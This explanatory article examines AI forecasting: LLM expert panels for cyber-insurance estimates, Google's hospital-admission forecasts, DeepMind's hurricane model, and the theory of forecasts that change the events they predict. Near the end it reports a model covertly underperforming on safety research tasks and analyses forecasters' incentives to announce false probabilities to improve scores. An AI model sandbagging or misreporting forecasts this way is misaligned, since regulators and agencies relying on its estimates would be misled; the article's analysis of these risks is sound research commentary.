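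The five roles add little variety to the panel's estimates. On a set of ransomware questions, panelists with different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after the mediator's summary. Panelists with the same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after. An insurer should run the panel on several models and shouldn't treat a narrow spread in the final round as certainty.

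The target quantities have no outcomes to check against, so the researchers tested the panels on the known success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked for the missing figure. The errors below are averages in percentage points for panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Panels' error | Error from averaging the other agents |
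|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Find, exploit and patch flaws in 25 real systems | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking puzzles | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | Trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

The panels' estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true success rates. Memory doesn't explain this. When the researchers asked the models to state Cybench results without seeing the other agents' scores, the errors rose to between 13 and 19 points. The panels did need to know which agents they were judging. With the names of agents and benchmarks hidden, the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. (Anyone who simply averages the visible scores will get a negative correlation on this test, because leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the rest.)

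The test is still easy. A panelist estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30% because it was probably weaker than a model that scored 38% and clearly stronger than one that scored 22.5%. Estimating a value between two known ones is much simpler than estimating the danger of something new. On CyberGym, calibration was worst where the hidden agent had outperformed every agent on the list, and an insurer faces the same situation when a more capable model comes out. The benchmark tests also used only the first round, so they can't show whether the discussion improves the estimates.

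### Comparison with human panels

The researchers also reran two studies in which people had estimated cyber risks. In one, by Murray and colleagues, experts judged how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from a language model, given the hardest hacking puzzle that model could solve. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5.0 percentage points of one human panel on average. But the two human panels were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from the other. Nobody knows which panel was right, so agreement with either is weak evidence of accuracy.

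A study by Barrett and colleagues covered ten quantities in a ransomware scenario, including the average ransom. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give an average of $550,000. The nine human experts assumed the question covered only victims who pay, and their median estimate for the least capable AI model was $550,000. In each AI panel, four of the five panelists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks.

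Discussion then made the Opus panel worse. The only Opus panelist who had answered as the experts did cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and suggested that the others were mixing ransom size with the chance of payment. After the researchers reworded the question, every panelist's estimate for the least capable model was within 6% of $550,000.

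*Scalable Delphi* presents this as an advantage of the method, because the researchers could trace the misunderstanding and rerun the panel cheaply. That is fair, since a human panel that misread a question would be expensive to reconvene. But it was the human estimates that revealed the error. The Opus panelists never mentioned the multiplication in their written reasons, and it appeared only in the model's longer reasoning record. An insurer with no human panel for comparison could have used a loss figure about a third of the intended one.

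### From benchmarks to real attacks

A hacking benchmark has a fixed target and a program that checks the answer. A real attack depends on who tries, how often they try, and whether a defender notices, and the AI panels disagreed most about exactly those quantities. These are the final medians for the scenario with the most capable AI model:

| Panel | Attackers | Attempts by each | Total attempts |
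|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The Opus panel's figures imply 13 times as many attacks as the experts' do. GPT-5.1 and Opus did about equally well on the benchmarks, so an insurer can't use those scores to choose between their totals. GPT-5.1's total is close to the experts', but that doesn't show it is more accurate, since the experts were guessing too.

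The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. AI panels' estimates are thus close to experts' when the question is close to a known figure, and differ more as the question gets further from one.

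So far this is a research method for filling in risk models, and the evidence supports using it to write a first draft that specialists then check. A better test would have the panels forecast cyber events whose outcomes will become known, such as the number of ransomware incidents companies report to a regulator next quarter. These counts miss attacks that victims conceal, but they would at least test the panels on attackers' behaviour.

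### Weekly forecasts of hospital admissions

Forecasts of respiratory disease in the United States can be checked against new outcomes every week. Teams from universities, health departments and companies predict, up to four weeks ahead, how many patients hospitals in each state will admit with flu, COVID-19 or RSV, a common respiratory virus. They send their forecasts to hubs coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and each hub combines them into an ensemble. According to *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, the flu ensemble has ranked among the top forecasts every year, so it is a high standard for an AI system to meet.

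The teams submit ranges as well as single numbers, and the hubs score them with the weighted interval score. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(u − l) + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the range

For a 90% range, α is 0.1. A range of 100 to 200 admissions scores 100 points if the outcome is 150, but 500 points if it is 220, because each of the 20 admissions outside the range adds 20 points. The full score, where lower is better, is a weighted average of these penalties over several ranges, together with the error of the median.

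Google's entry comes from Empirical Research Assistance, a system in which a language model writes forecasting programs, tests them on past data, and develops the best ones through thousands of variants. The finished programs, rather than the language model, forecast admissions. This division of labour makes sense, since Xu and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialized models. In one experiment they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

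### A backtest with revised data

Google first tested the system on the 2024–25 season, which had already ended. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) reports that the system outperformed the COVID-19 ensemble in most of the 52 states and territories. Its average score was 25.9, against 29.1 for the ensemble. Lower scores are better, so this was an 11% improvement.

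Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, trace the improvement to a form of leakage that involves no memorized news. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the number that a forecaster sees on the day can differ greatly from the final one. The ensemble had worked from the early figures, while Google's programs received the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure later changed:

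| Later change in the latest figure | Google's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Google had no advantage where the figures had hardly changed. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of the total difference. The reference date of 28 December 2024, when holidays had disrupted reporting, accounted for 28%.

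Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole gain to this leak. They are probably right, but the table doesn't quite prove it, because revisions may be largest in weeks when admissions are changing fast, and a better forecaster would also gain most in those weeks. Rerunning the programs on the figures available at the time would show how much of the gain came from the leak. Even if Bracher and Funk are right, an automated system matched an ensemble that many expert teams had built, a result they call impressive.

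### The live season

Google then entered the live competition, where corrected figures can't leak into the forecasts because they don't exist yet. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that a combination of the system's programs consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensembles for all three diseases in 2025–26. Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* that this combination had the best average accuracy for each disease over the season.

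These accounts come from Google, and Google Research (2026) discloses that Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is a consultant on the project. He is also a co-author of Martinson's paper. These ties matter less than usual because the hubs collect every team's forecast before the outcome and outsiders can recalculate the scores. Bracher and Funk, who found the flaw in the earlier study, call the live performance convincing. They also caution that relative performance can fluctuate markedly over time, and the live results cover one season.

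The choice of score affects such rankings. Google's published ranking from April uses the logarithm of admissions, so predicting half the true number is penalized about equally in Wyoming and Texas. An official deciding where to send extra staff may care more about the absolute number of patients. Scoring on that number gives large states and winter peaks more weight. The two approaches can rank a model very differently. Influpaint, for example, is a flu model that uses the technique behind AI image generators rather than a language model. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that it came first of 36 models in 2024–25 on the absolute weighted interval score, but eleventh on a relative version.

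CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) listed Google's model among the contributors to the agency's flu forecast. The ensemble that Google is trying to beat therefore includes Google's own model. Because CDC uses the AI forecast as one input among many, an inaccurate Google forecast in any one week would have a limited effect on the ensemble.

### When the trend changes

A forecast's average accuracy over a season is a poor guide to its accuracy in the weeks when an epidemic changes direction, which are often the weeks when officials most need a forecast. These changes are hard to predict partly because they may depend on decisions nobody has made yet. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model estimates how much contact people will have next week. An epidemic model uses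 this estimate to predict infections, and the language model uses that prediction to estimate contact for the week after. The cycle repeats for four weeks.

The system forecast hospital admissions better than a version that kept contact at its latest level, especially at longer horizons. Its projections of contact stayed close to its hindsight estimates while policies stayed the same, but diverged from them when governments changed the rules after the forecast date. No forecaster could have been sure of those changes, but a human expert who expected a lockdown could have given it a probability, which a single projected path of contact leaves out. Constant contact is also a weak baseline, because people change their behaviour as an epidemic grows more dangerous. The test replayed a past wave, so information about that wave in the training data may have improved the forecasts.

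CDC's experts also use more than one projection for a whole season. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes two modelled COVID-19 scenarios, one in which a variant able to evade some existing immunity emerged and one in which it didn't.

The health agency's question about bird flu is more like that outlook than like the weekly forecasts. Google's record is good evidence about its forecasts of hospital admissions for familiar diseases over the next four weeks, but it has almost no bearing on whether the strain will begin to spread between people. If that happened, similar programs might soon help hospitals plan. Martinson's team reports that the system coped with RSV when little data was available, though RSV is a known virus with a regular season.

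### Hurricane forecasts in 2025

The National Hurricane Center (NHC), the US agency that issues official hurricane forecasts, gets the fastest feedback. Every six hours while a storm is active, NHC forecasters predict its position and maximum wind up to 120 hours ahead. After each season, NHC compares these forecasts, and those of the computer models its forecasters consult, with its final reconstruction of each storm.

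The AI models used to forecast storms are weather models, not language models, so they don't process news reports or produce arguments. As the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains, most of these models use decades of reconstructed global weather data to learn how wind, pressure and temperature change together, then apply those patterns to current conditions. Conventional models solve physical equations, which requires an enormous supercomputer for each forecast.

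Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, measure skill as the improvement over a simple baseline that knows only past storms and the current storm's motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline's error − forecast's error) / baseline's error

In the Atlantic in 2025, NHC's two-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 53 nautical miles. Their skill was 72%, so the baseline's error must have been about 190 nautical miles. The next table compares the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model.

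| Forecast | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Position | DeepMind slightly better from 12 to 72 hours | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours |
| Maximum wind | NHC better at 12 and 96 hours, otherwise about equal | NHC among the best throughout; DeepMind the best single model only up to 48 hours |

NHC compared the models on identical sets of forecasts, so no model was given easier ones. But the 240 Atlantic forecasts NHC issued in 2025 are a smaller sample than they appear, because they covered only 13 storms and a model that misjudges a storm at noon will often misjudge it again at six. The comparison also excludes the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the Pacific, which DeepMind's model did not cover. A slight lead in one ocean could be luck, but leads in both make that less likely.

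NHC's forecasters could also see DeepMind's predictions when they made their own, much as Metaculus's Pros have access to chatbots. The table therefore can't show how well the forecasters would have done without DeepMind's model.

An AI model that predicts a storm's path well may also fail to predict its strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), a report from a Florida television station, describes an AI model from the European weather centre that was excellent at forecasting position in 2025 but showed no skill at forecasting wind. The centre's conventional model had little or no skill on wind either, so the weakness may not be specific to AI. An agency still has to check a model separately on each quantity it needs.

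The most dangerous storms, and the hardest to forecast, are those whose winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. NHC scores forecasts of these jumps by dividing the number of correct warnings by the number of times a jump was forecast, occurred, or both. The score ignores the many days when no jump was forecast and none occurred, so a forecaster who always predicts "no jump" gets zero. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models. Most of that period was before NHC began using DeepMind's model, so it is unclear whether people still have an advantage.

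### The 2026 season and storms beyond the record

DeepMind's hurricane model did well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) relies on figures that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, shared in September. Up to September 6, the model had smaller position errors than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific, and in the Atlantic it also beat NHC's official forecast. A weighted combination of models forecast wind best. NHC released its 2025 verification at the end of March 2026, so it will probably publish its own 2026 figures in spring 2027.

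Hogsett, who manages the introduction of new tools at NHC, gives "a resounding 'no'" to the question of whether AI will replace human forecasters. He also says the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That has been true of the older models over several years, but NHC's own verification shows it was not true of DeepMind's position forecasts in 2025. His better argument concerns the rest of the job, which doesn't require forecasters to be more accurate than the model on an average day. They have to notice when a new model goes wrong, reconcile conflicting forecasts, and explain the danger to people who must decide whether to leave home.

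The National Hurricane Center (NHC) spent 2024 and 2025 testing AI models and learning their weaknesses, and its forecasters first used them for live forecasts in the 2025 season. The forecasters use AI models alongside conventional ones, partly because the two types make different errors. AI models also need little computing power to run, so NHC hopes to produce thousands of possible paths for a storm and better understand the unlikely but dangerous ones.

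Hurricane Melissa, which reached Category 5, the highest class, struck Jamaica in October 2025. According to slides from NOAA, the parent agency of the National Hurricane Center (NHC), DeepMind's model predicted Melissa's path about as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and considerably better than every other individual model. NHC's forecast of the storm's position four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. Five days before landfall, NHC had predicted that Melissa would strengthen rapidly to Category 4.

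Melissa was a severe test, but a model could learn from earlier Category 5 storms. If a storm were stronger than any on record, a model trained only on past weather would have no close example to follow. The equations in a conventional model would still apply, although such models simplify much of what happens inside a storm. An AI model might have learned enough about how storms grow to extrapolate correctly, but its average error over ordinary seasons can't show whether it has. NHC therefore has good reason to keep running conventional models even if AI models continue to beat them, and to be suspicious when the two disagree about an exceptional storm.

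### Why trust came sooner in some fields

| | Cyber risk | Respiratory disease | Hurricanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Security specialists | Modelling teams and CDC | NHC forecasters |
| Source of the AI estimate | Language models with a briefing | Programs that a language model wrote | A weather model |
| Outcomes | None for the quantity itself | Weekly | Within five days |
| Who checks | The method's developers | Public hubs | NHC |
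| Current use | Research | One of many inputs | Guidance for the official forecast |

Agencies have relied on AI soonest where outcomes are frequent and public and someone other than the developer scores the forecasts. NHC publishes its own failures, such as narrowly missing its official accuracy target for two-day position forecasts in 2025. When DeepMind offered a model, NHC could add it to a comparison that had existed for decades. CDC's hubs could do the same with Google's forecasts. But the hubs are open to many teams, so being included in the ensemble shows less trust than having a role in hurricane warnings.

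Three fields are too few to prove that checking forecasts against outcomes caused people to trust them. Frequent outcomes also give developers more data to learn from, so the AI models may be better in those fields. NHC also worked directly with DeepMind on the hurricane model and probably understood it better than an ordinary buyer would. But even if these explanations are right, they give someone buying a forecast of a rare disaster little reason to trust it, because a field with few outcomes provides little data for developers to learn from and no good way for buyers to check the forecasts.

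Conflict forecasting covers both frequent and rare events. Counts of protests and battles are published regularly, so a foreign ministry could score forecasts of them much as CDC does for flu. War between two particular states is rare, more like the start of a pandemic, and a model's good record on next month's protests would be weak evidence that it could foresee such a war.

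## Forecasts that change the events they predict

A forecast is performative if announcing or using it changes the chance of the event it predicts. A forecast of a hurricane's path is not performative, because the storm follows the same path whatever the National Hurricane Center publishes. A newspaper report that a bank will probably run out of cash is self-fulfilling, because some customers will withdraw their savings when they read it, and enough withdrawals will bring the bank down. An outbreak warning can be self-defeating, because officials who believe it may act in time to prevent the outbreak.

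Suppose the health agency can order a cull of infected poultry, which would cut the chance that the flu strain spreads between people from 20% to 2%. It will order the cull only if the forecast is above 10%. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast above 10% leads to a cull and a true chance of 2%, while any other forecast leads to no cull and a true chance of 20%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes the same problem for COVID-19, where officials impose social distancing only when the forecast is high.

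In this case, the panel's 20% and the AI forecaster's 2% could both be right. The 20% might be the risk without a cull, and the 2% the risk if officials respond. The agency would have to find out which assumption each forecast was based on before deciding which to believe. The vaccine decision is less affected, because a stockpile reduces the harm from an outbreak but hardly changes the chance that the strain begins to spread.

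### Stable forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework that most later work uses. Machine learning normally assumes that a model's predictions do not affect the outcomes it is tested on. The framework instead lets the distribution of outcomes depend on the model in use. In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers whom its model rates as risky, and the higher payments make those borrowers more likely to default.

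For a single event, let q(p) be the chance that it happens once a forecaster has announced probability p. A forecast is stable if p = q(p), meaning that it is right given its own effects. The forecast that scores best is the one with the lowest expected Brier score:

(p − q(p))² + q(p) × (1 − q(p))

When a forecast is performative, the forecaster can lower the second term, the event's own unpredictability, by announcing a number that makes the event easier to predict. A hurricane forecaster can't do this, because the forecast doesn't affect the storm.

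Suppose that announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecast is stable when it matches the chance it produces, so p = 0.1 + 0.8p, which gives p = 50%.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

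The only honest forecast has the worst score in the table. A forecaster who cares only about the score will announce 0% or 100%, although both are false, and will have no preference between a calm week and a bank collapse. The log score would deter announcements of complete certainty, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under that score, the best announcements are about 4% and 96%, when the true chances would be 13% and 87% respectively.

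Developers usually respond to changing outcomes by retraining the model on new data. If the first published forecast were 20%, runs would occur at 26% of banks. The retrained model would then forecast 26%, and runs would occur at 31%. After ten rounds the forecast would be 47%, and it would eventually settle at 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is well behaved and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable model can have the largest error of any model, as it does in this example. Retraining also needs many similar events in each round, so it can't be used for pandemics.

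When a forecast has less influence on the event, the stable forecast and the best-scoring forecast are closer. If the chance of a run is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast probability, the stable forecast is 75%. The best-scoring forecast is 83%, which produces a true chance of 77%. Exaggerating improves the expected Brier score by only 0.004, so even a mild preference for honesty would outweigh the gain.

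### Why honest scoring is hard

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better scoring rule could make the stable forecast score best. They treat a forecast as honest if it is stable, meaning that it matches what the forecaster would believe after announcing it. They prove that for every proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single stable forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never stable, unless it is an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

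The distortion also has a proven limit. Under the Brier score, a yes-or-no forecast that maximizes the expected score can miss the true chance by at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the strength of its influence. If each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by no more than 0.2 points, the error can't exceed 10 points. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the average error was about as large as overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7.

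For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, provided the forecast's influence on the event has a known upper limit. These rules are impractical because the rewards grow exponentially across the probability scale. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%. Any rule with the same guarantee has this problem, and no rule can give that guarantee for questions with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model also includes audits.

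Honesty also may not determine which forecast to publish. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if the newspaper printed it. A reader would much prefer the bank to face a 10% risk, but the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, so the choice between them has to be based on something other than accuracy.

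None of this shows that present AI forecasters try to steer events. Training a model on questions that have already resolved does not reward it for influencing them. The incentive appears when training uses events that happened after the model's forecasts were published. Choosing between systems by their track records can have a similar effect without such training. If one system habitually answers 0% about bank runs and another gives the stable 50%, an agency that chooses this way will buy the first.

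### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors have long used statistical models to predict outcomes and decide on treatment. Hospitals usually judge these models by their accuracy, as an agency would judge an AI forecaster. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows how a model can be accurate even though using it makes patients worse off.

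In one example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects, so it reserves the therapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

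To illustrate what happens to the accuracy score, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and every patient received radiotherapy before the hospital adopted the model.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half | 0.60 | 0.70 |

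For every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours, twenty more die within six months, and the model looks better at telling survivors from non-survivors. A hospital that monitored only how well the model separates the two groups would conclude that it had improved.

A calibration check would detect a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good, because predictions would also stop matching outcomes if doctors gave high-risk patients extra treatment and saved many of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated on past records and stays calibrated in use hasn't helped patients, because their treatment either stayed the same or changed only where it made no difference.

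These are theorems about a simplified hospital with one treatment and two groups of patients. They show that a model can predict accurately while its use harms patients, but not how often this happens. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue in their 2023 preprint that American and European drug regulators are nevertheless preparing to monitor mainly predictive performance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes a related point about social predictions in general. Its methods can find predictors that influence outcomes and still make forecasts that no feasible test could distinguish from the truth, so passing such a test doesn't make a predictor valuable.

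Retraining can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for patients who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The next version, trained on those deaths, estimates their chance at 0%. Even if the technology had improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no data to show it.

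Balcarcel and colleagues compare this with a self-defeating case. A model warns that a patient with an infection will suffer a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours, and doctors prevent it with fluids and drugs. The warning then looks like a false alarm. The better the treatment works, the less accurate the model appears, so the hospital may switch it off even though its warnings helped patients. Health agencies face the same risk whenever they act on a good outbreak warning.

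### What happens to markets when ChatGPT fails

Unexpected ChatGPT outages serve as rough experiments on how AI affects trading. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, found that American share trading fell during outages. According to Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches, volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6% below average during eight major outages in 2023. Prices also varied less, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a drop in trading by well-informed investors. They found that trading with AI help made prices more informative in the long run.

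*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion from 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. During the outages, trading volume among ordinary investors fell by 5.6%, and the part of volatility that affects the whole market fell by 27.5%. Share prices also moved together less than at the same time of day in the preceding week. The paper infers that ChatGPT gives many investors similar ideas at once. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall further in the few minutes after heavy selling by ordinary investors and then rebound within days, which suggests overreaction.

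The evidence for overreaction is weak. In He's main test for it, none of the differences in selling between outages and normal trading is significant at the usual 5% level. The 27.5% figure is also less certain than a sample of 2,340 stocks might suggest, because market-wide volatility affects them all and there were only 21 outages. The finding that people trade less without ChatGPT is firmer, since both studies report it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which both interpretations could be true. In that model, AI first makes prices more accurate by spreading information, then makes them less accurate as more traders share the same errors.

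An outage removes everything people do with ChatGPT, including summarizing company reports, so these studies don't isolate the effect of AI forecasts. Two other studies come closer to isolating it. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research in which ordinary investors' trades began to follow the AI's reading of company news almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and stopped following it during outages. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) asked ten models how shares in companies with good environmental and social records would perform. The models' average answer was +1.19 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with +0.57 from professional fund managers. Li and Yu also studied more than 36,000 analyst reports and found that analysts became more optimistic about such companies after starting to use language models.

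If investors follow those analysts, the shares will rise for a while and the models' forecast will look correct. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns of this effect when many AI systems trade on the same false signal. A researcher quoted by CUHK Business School thinks that chatbots mostly reflect the market's existing mood, but concedes that users could push a price up if they act on the answers together. So far there is decent evidence that AI output changes what people trade and recommend, but much less evidence that an AI forecast has caused the outcome it predicted.

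### Readers who act on forecasts about AI

AI forecasters increasingly answer questions about AI, a subject that includes their own use. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the field's unsolved problems.

Forecasts of AI incidents are likely to be self-defeating. A company that expects a serious accident will probably add safeguards before it releases a model, while a reassuring forecast may lead it to release the model more widely with fewer checks. Forecasts of AI progress could be either self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A prediction of rapid advances could attract investment and speed up progress, or it could persuade governments to restrict it. Employers who read that AI will soon replace junior staff in an occupation might stop hiring them before AI can do their work. Students might avoid the occupation too, which would eventually leave employers short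 of staff.

The treaty forecasts that Astral Codex Ten obtained could have affected the outcome they predicted. If the treaty's supporters had believed the forecasts and stopped giving money, the chance of a treaty might have fallen further. The effect would probably have been slight, since two governments would have to sign. Still, a forecast that assumes campaigning will continue is a poor guide to whether campaigning is worthwhile.

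Most forecasts have too little influence on the events they predict for this to matter. An agency can check by asking who would act differently if the forecast were twice as high, and how much that could change the outcome. The agency has reason for concern if a minister would respond by closing the poultry markets. If only historians will read the forecast, the agency can assume it won't affect the outcome.

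### One model that forecasts and acts

Feedback becomes more direct when the system that makes a forecast can also act on it. In the trading experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each model could search the web and buy contracts on Kalshi. The models had little power over what happened because their accounts were small and the questions were about outside events. But if a system that managed savings for millions of people forecast a bank run and then moved its clients' deposits, it could cause the run, and its accuracy would reflect its power over the outcome.

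This can happen without a dishonest motive. Copies of one model that read the same news will often reach the same conclusion, so when a newspaper asks one copy about the bank, that copy is partly predicting what the customers' copies will do. Its forecasts might be excellent for that reason, and would get worse if customers switched to a different model.

Simulated markets suggest that trading on AI forecasts can make prices more or less accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. That result depends on the models sharing accurate information. If the information were wrong, their agreement would push prices away from the true value. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders produced price bubbles like those in experiments with people. People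 often fail to act on what they expect, which slows the feedback between forecasts and prices. The AI traders' trades matched their expectations unusually closely, so the feedback does not seem to be slowed in this way when AI traders set prices.

To keep a forecasting record meaningful, a buyer could score the system separately on questions where neither it nor its copies can affect the outcome. That would leave fewer questions to score, and the buyer would need to know where else the model is in use, which the developer may not disclose.

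### A developer's model on its developer's risks

Suppose a regulator asks how likely a company's new AI system is to cause a serious accident within a year, and the most accurate forecaster available is that company's own model. The company has money at stake in the answer and could influence it through the training data, the instructions or the wording of the question, or by publishing only the most favourable of several runs. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that some AI companies' forecasters will be biased, or that governments will force a bias on them.

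The model may also do worse on such questions than its general record suggests. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done weaker work on some safety research than on comparable tasks. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a model's accuracy on elections and car sales carries over to questions about its own safety.

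Regulators could test for favouritism by having models from two companies, A and B, forecast the chance of an accident at each company. If A's model gives 2% for A and 6% for B, while B's model gives 6% for A and 2% for B, each model is probably biased toward its own developer. If A is safer, both models should give A the lower number. But the test can't reveal a bias toward the whole industry, because both models could underestimate the risk at every company.

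Outside forecasters are an alternative, and Astral Codex Ten mentions that Google DeepMind once used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models. Outsiders avoid the direct conflict of interest, as long as the company doesn't choose them or pay them according to their answer. But they are also likely to know less, since the developer holds the results of internal tests and the details of past near misses. A regulator could require the company to hand over that evidence and then have outsiders make the forecast. This would take time, and the company would still have some control over what the outsiders see.

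### Forecasts for each policy

The agency in the poultry example can avoid the problem by asking how likely the strain is to spread with a cull and how likely it is to spread without one. The answers, 2% and 20%, are both correct whatever the agency decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts solve the problem when the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy. Climate scientists similarly project temperatures for several levels of emissions.

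Conditioning the forecast on the cull may not be enough, because the forecast can also change the outcome in other ways. For example, farmers who hear the 20% figure might start hiding sick birds. The agency would then have to include farmers' behaviour among the conditions, and the number of questions would grow quickly.

The wording of the question is another difficulty. Governments usually order culls when the evidence is already alarming, so spread may be more likely in cases with a cull than in cases without one, even though the cull reduces it. An Astral Codex Ten post makes this point about asking whether a party would win an election if it nominated a certain candidate, since the nomination may be a sign of an economic crisis. The agency needs to ask what the cull would cause, with everything else as it is now. FutureSearch added causal forecasts like this to its system after reading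 a draft of the post. Nobody can fully check them, because only one of the two policies happens.

That gap also lets a forecaster cheat. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which option A has a 50% chance of success, option B has a 25% chance, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads her to pick A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives A 20%, she picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.19 because B's result is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never scored because she never tries A.

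Boeken and colleagues offer two ways to remove the incentive. One is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the forecaster to gain by encouraging a worse decision. The agency must then assign a value to every outcome in advance, and a forecaster who gave excellent advice may still lose the reward through bad luck.

The other is to subtract the unpredictability of the event from the score, so that making an event easier to predict earns nothing. If n comparable places followed the same policy, the forecaster gave each a probability f, and the event happened in a share s of them, the estimated error is

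(s − f)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

Suppose ten regions ordered culls, the forecaster gave each a 30% chance of an outbreak, and four had one. The formula estimates the squared error as 0.010 − 0.027, or −0.017. The estimate is right on average, but a true squared error can't be negative, so ten cases are too few to judge one forecaster. The formula needs at least two comparable cases for each policy, and a global pandemic provides only one.

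Competition between forecasters might also help. Boeken and colleagues cite work by Hudson in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss. Metaculus's head-to-head score works similarly, because a forecaster who makes an event more predictable also helps the rival predict it. The benefit would shrink if both forecasters were copies of one model.

### Sealed forecasts and short deadlines

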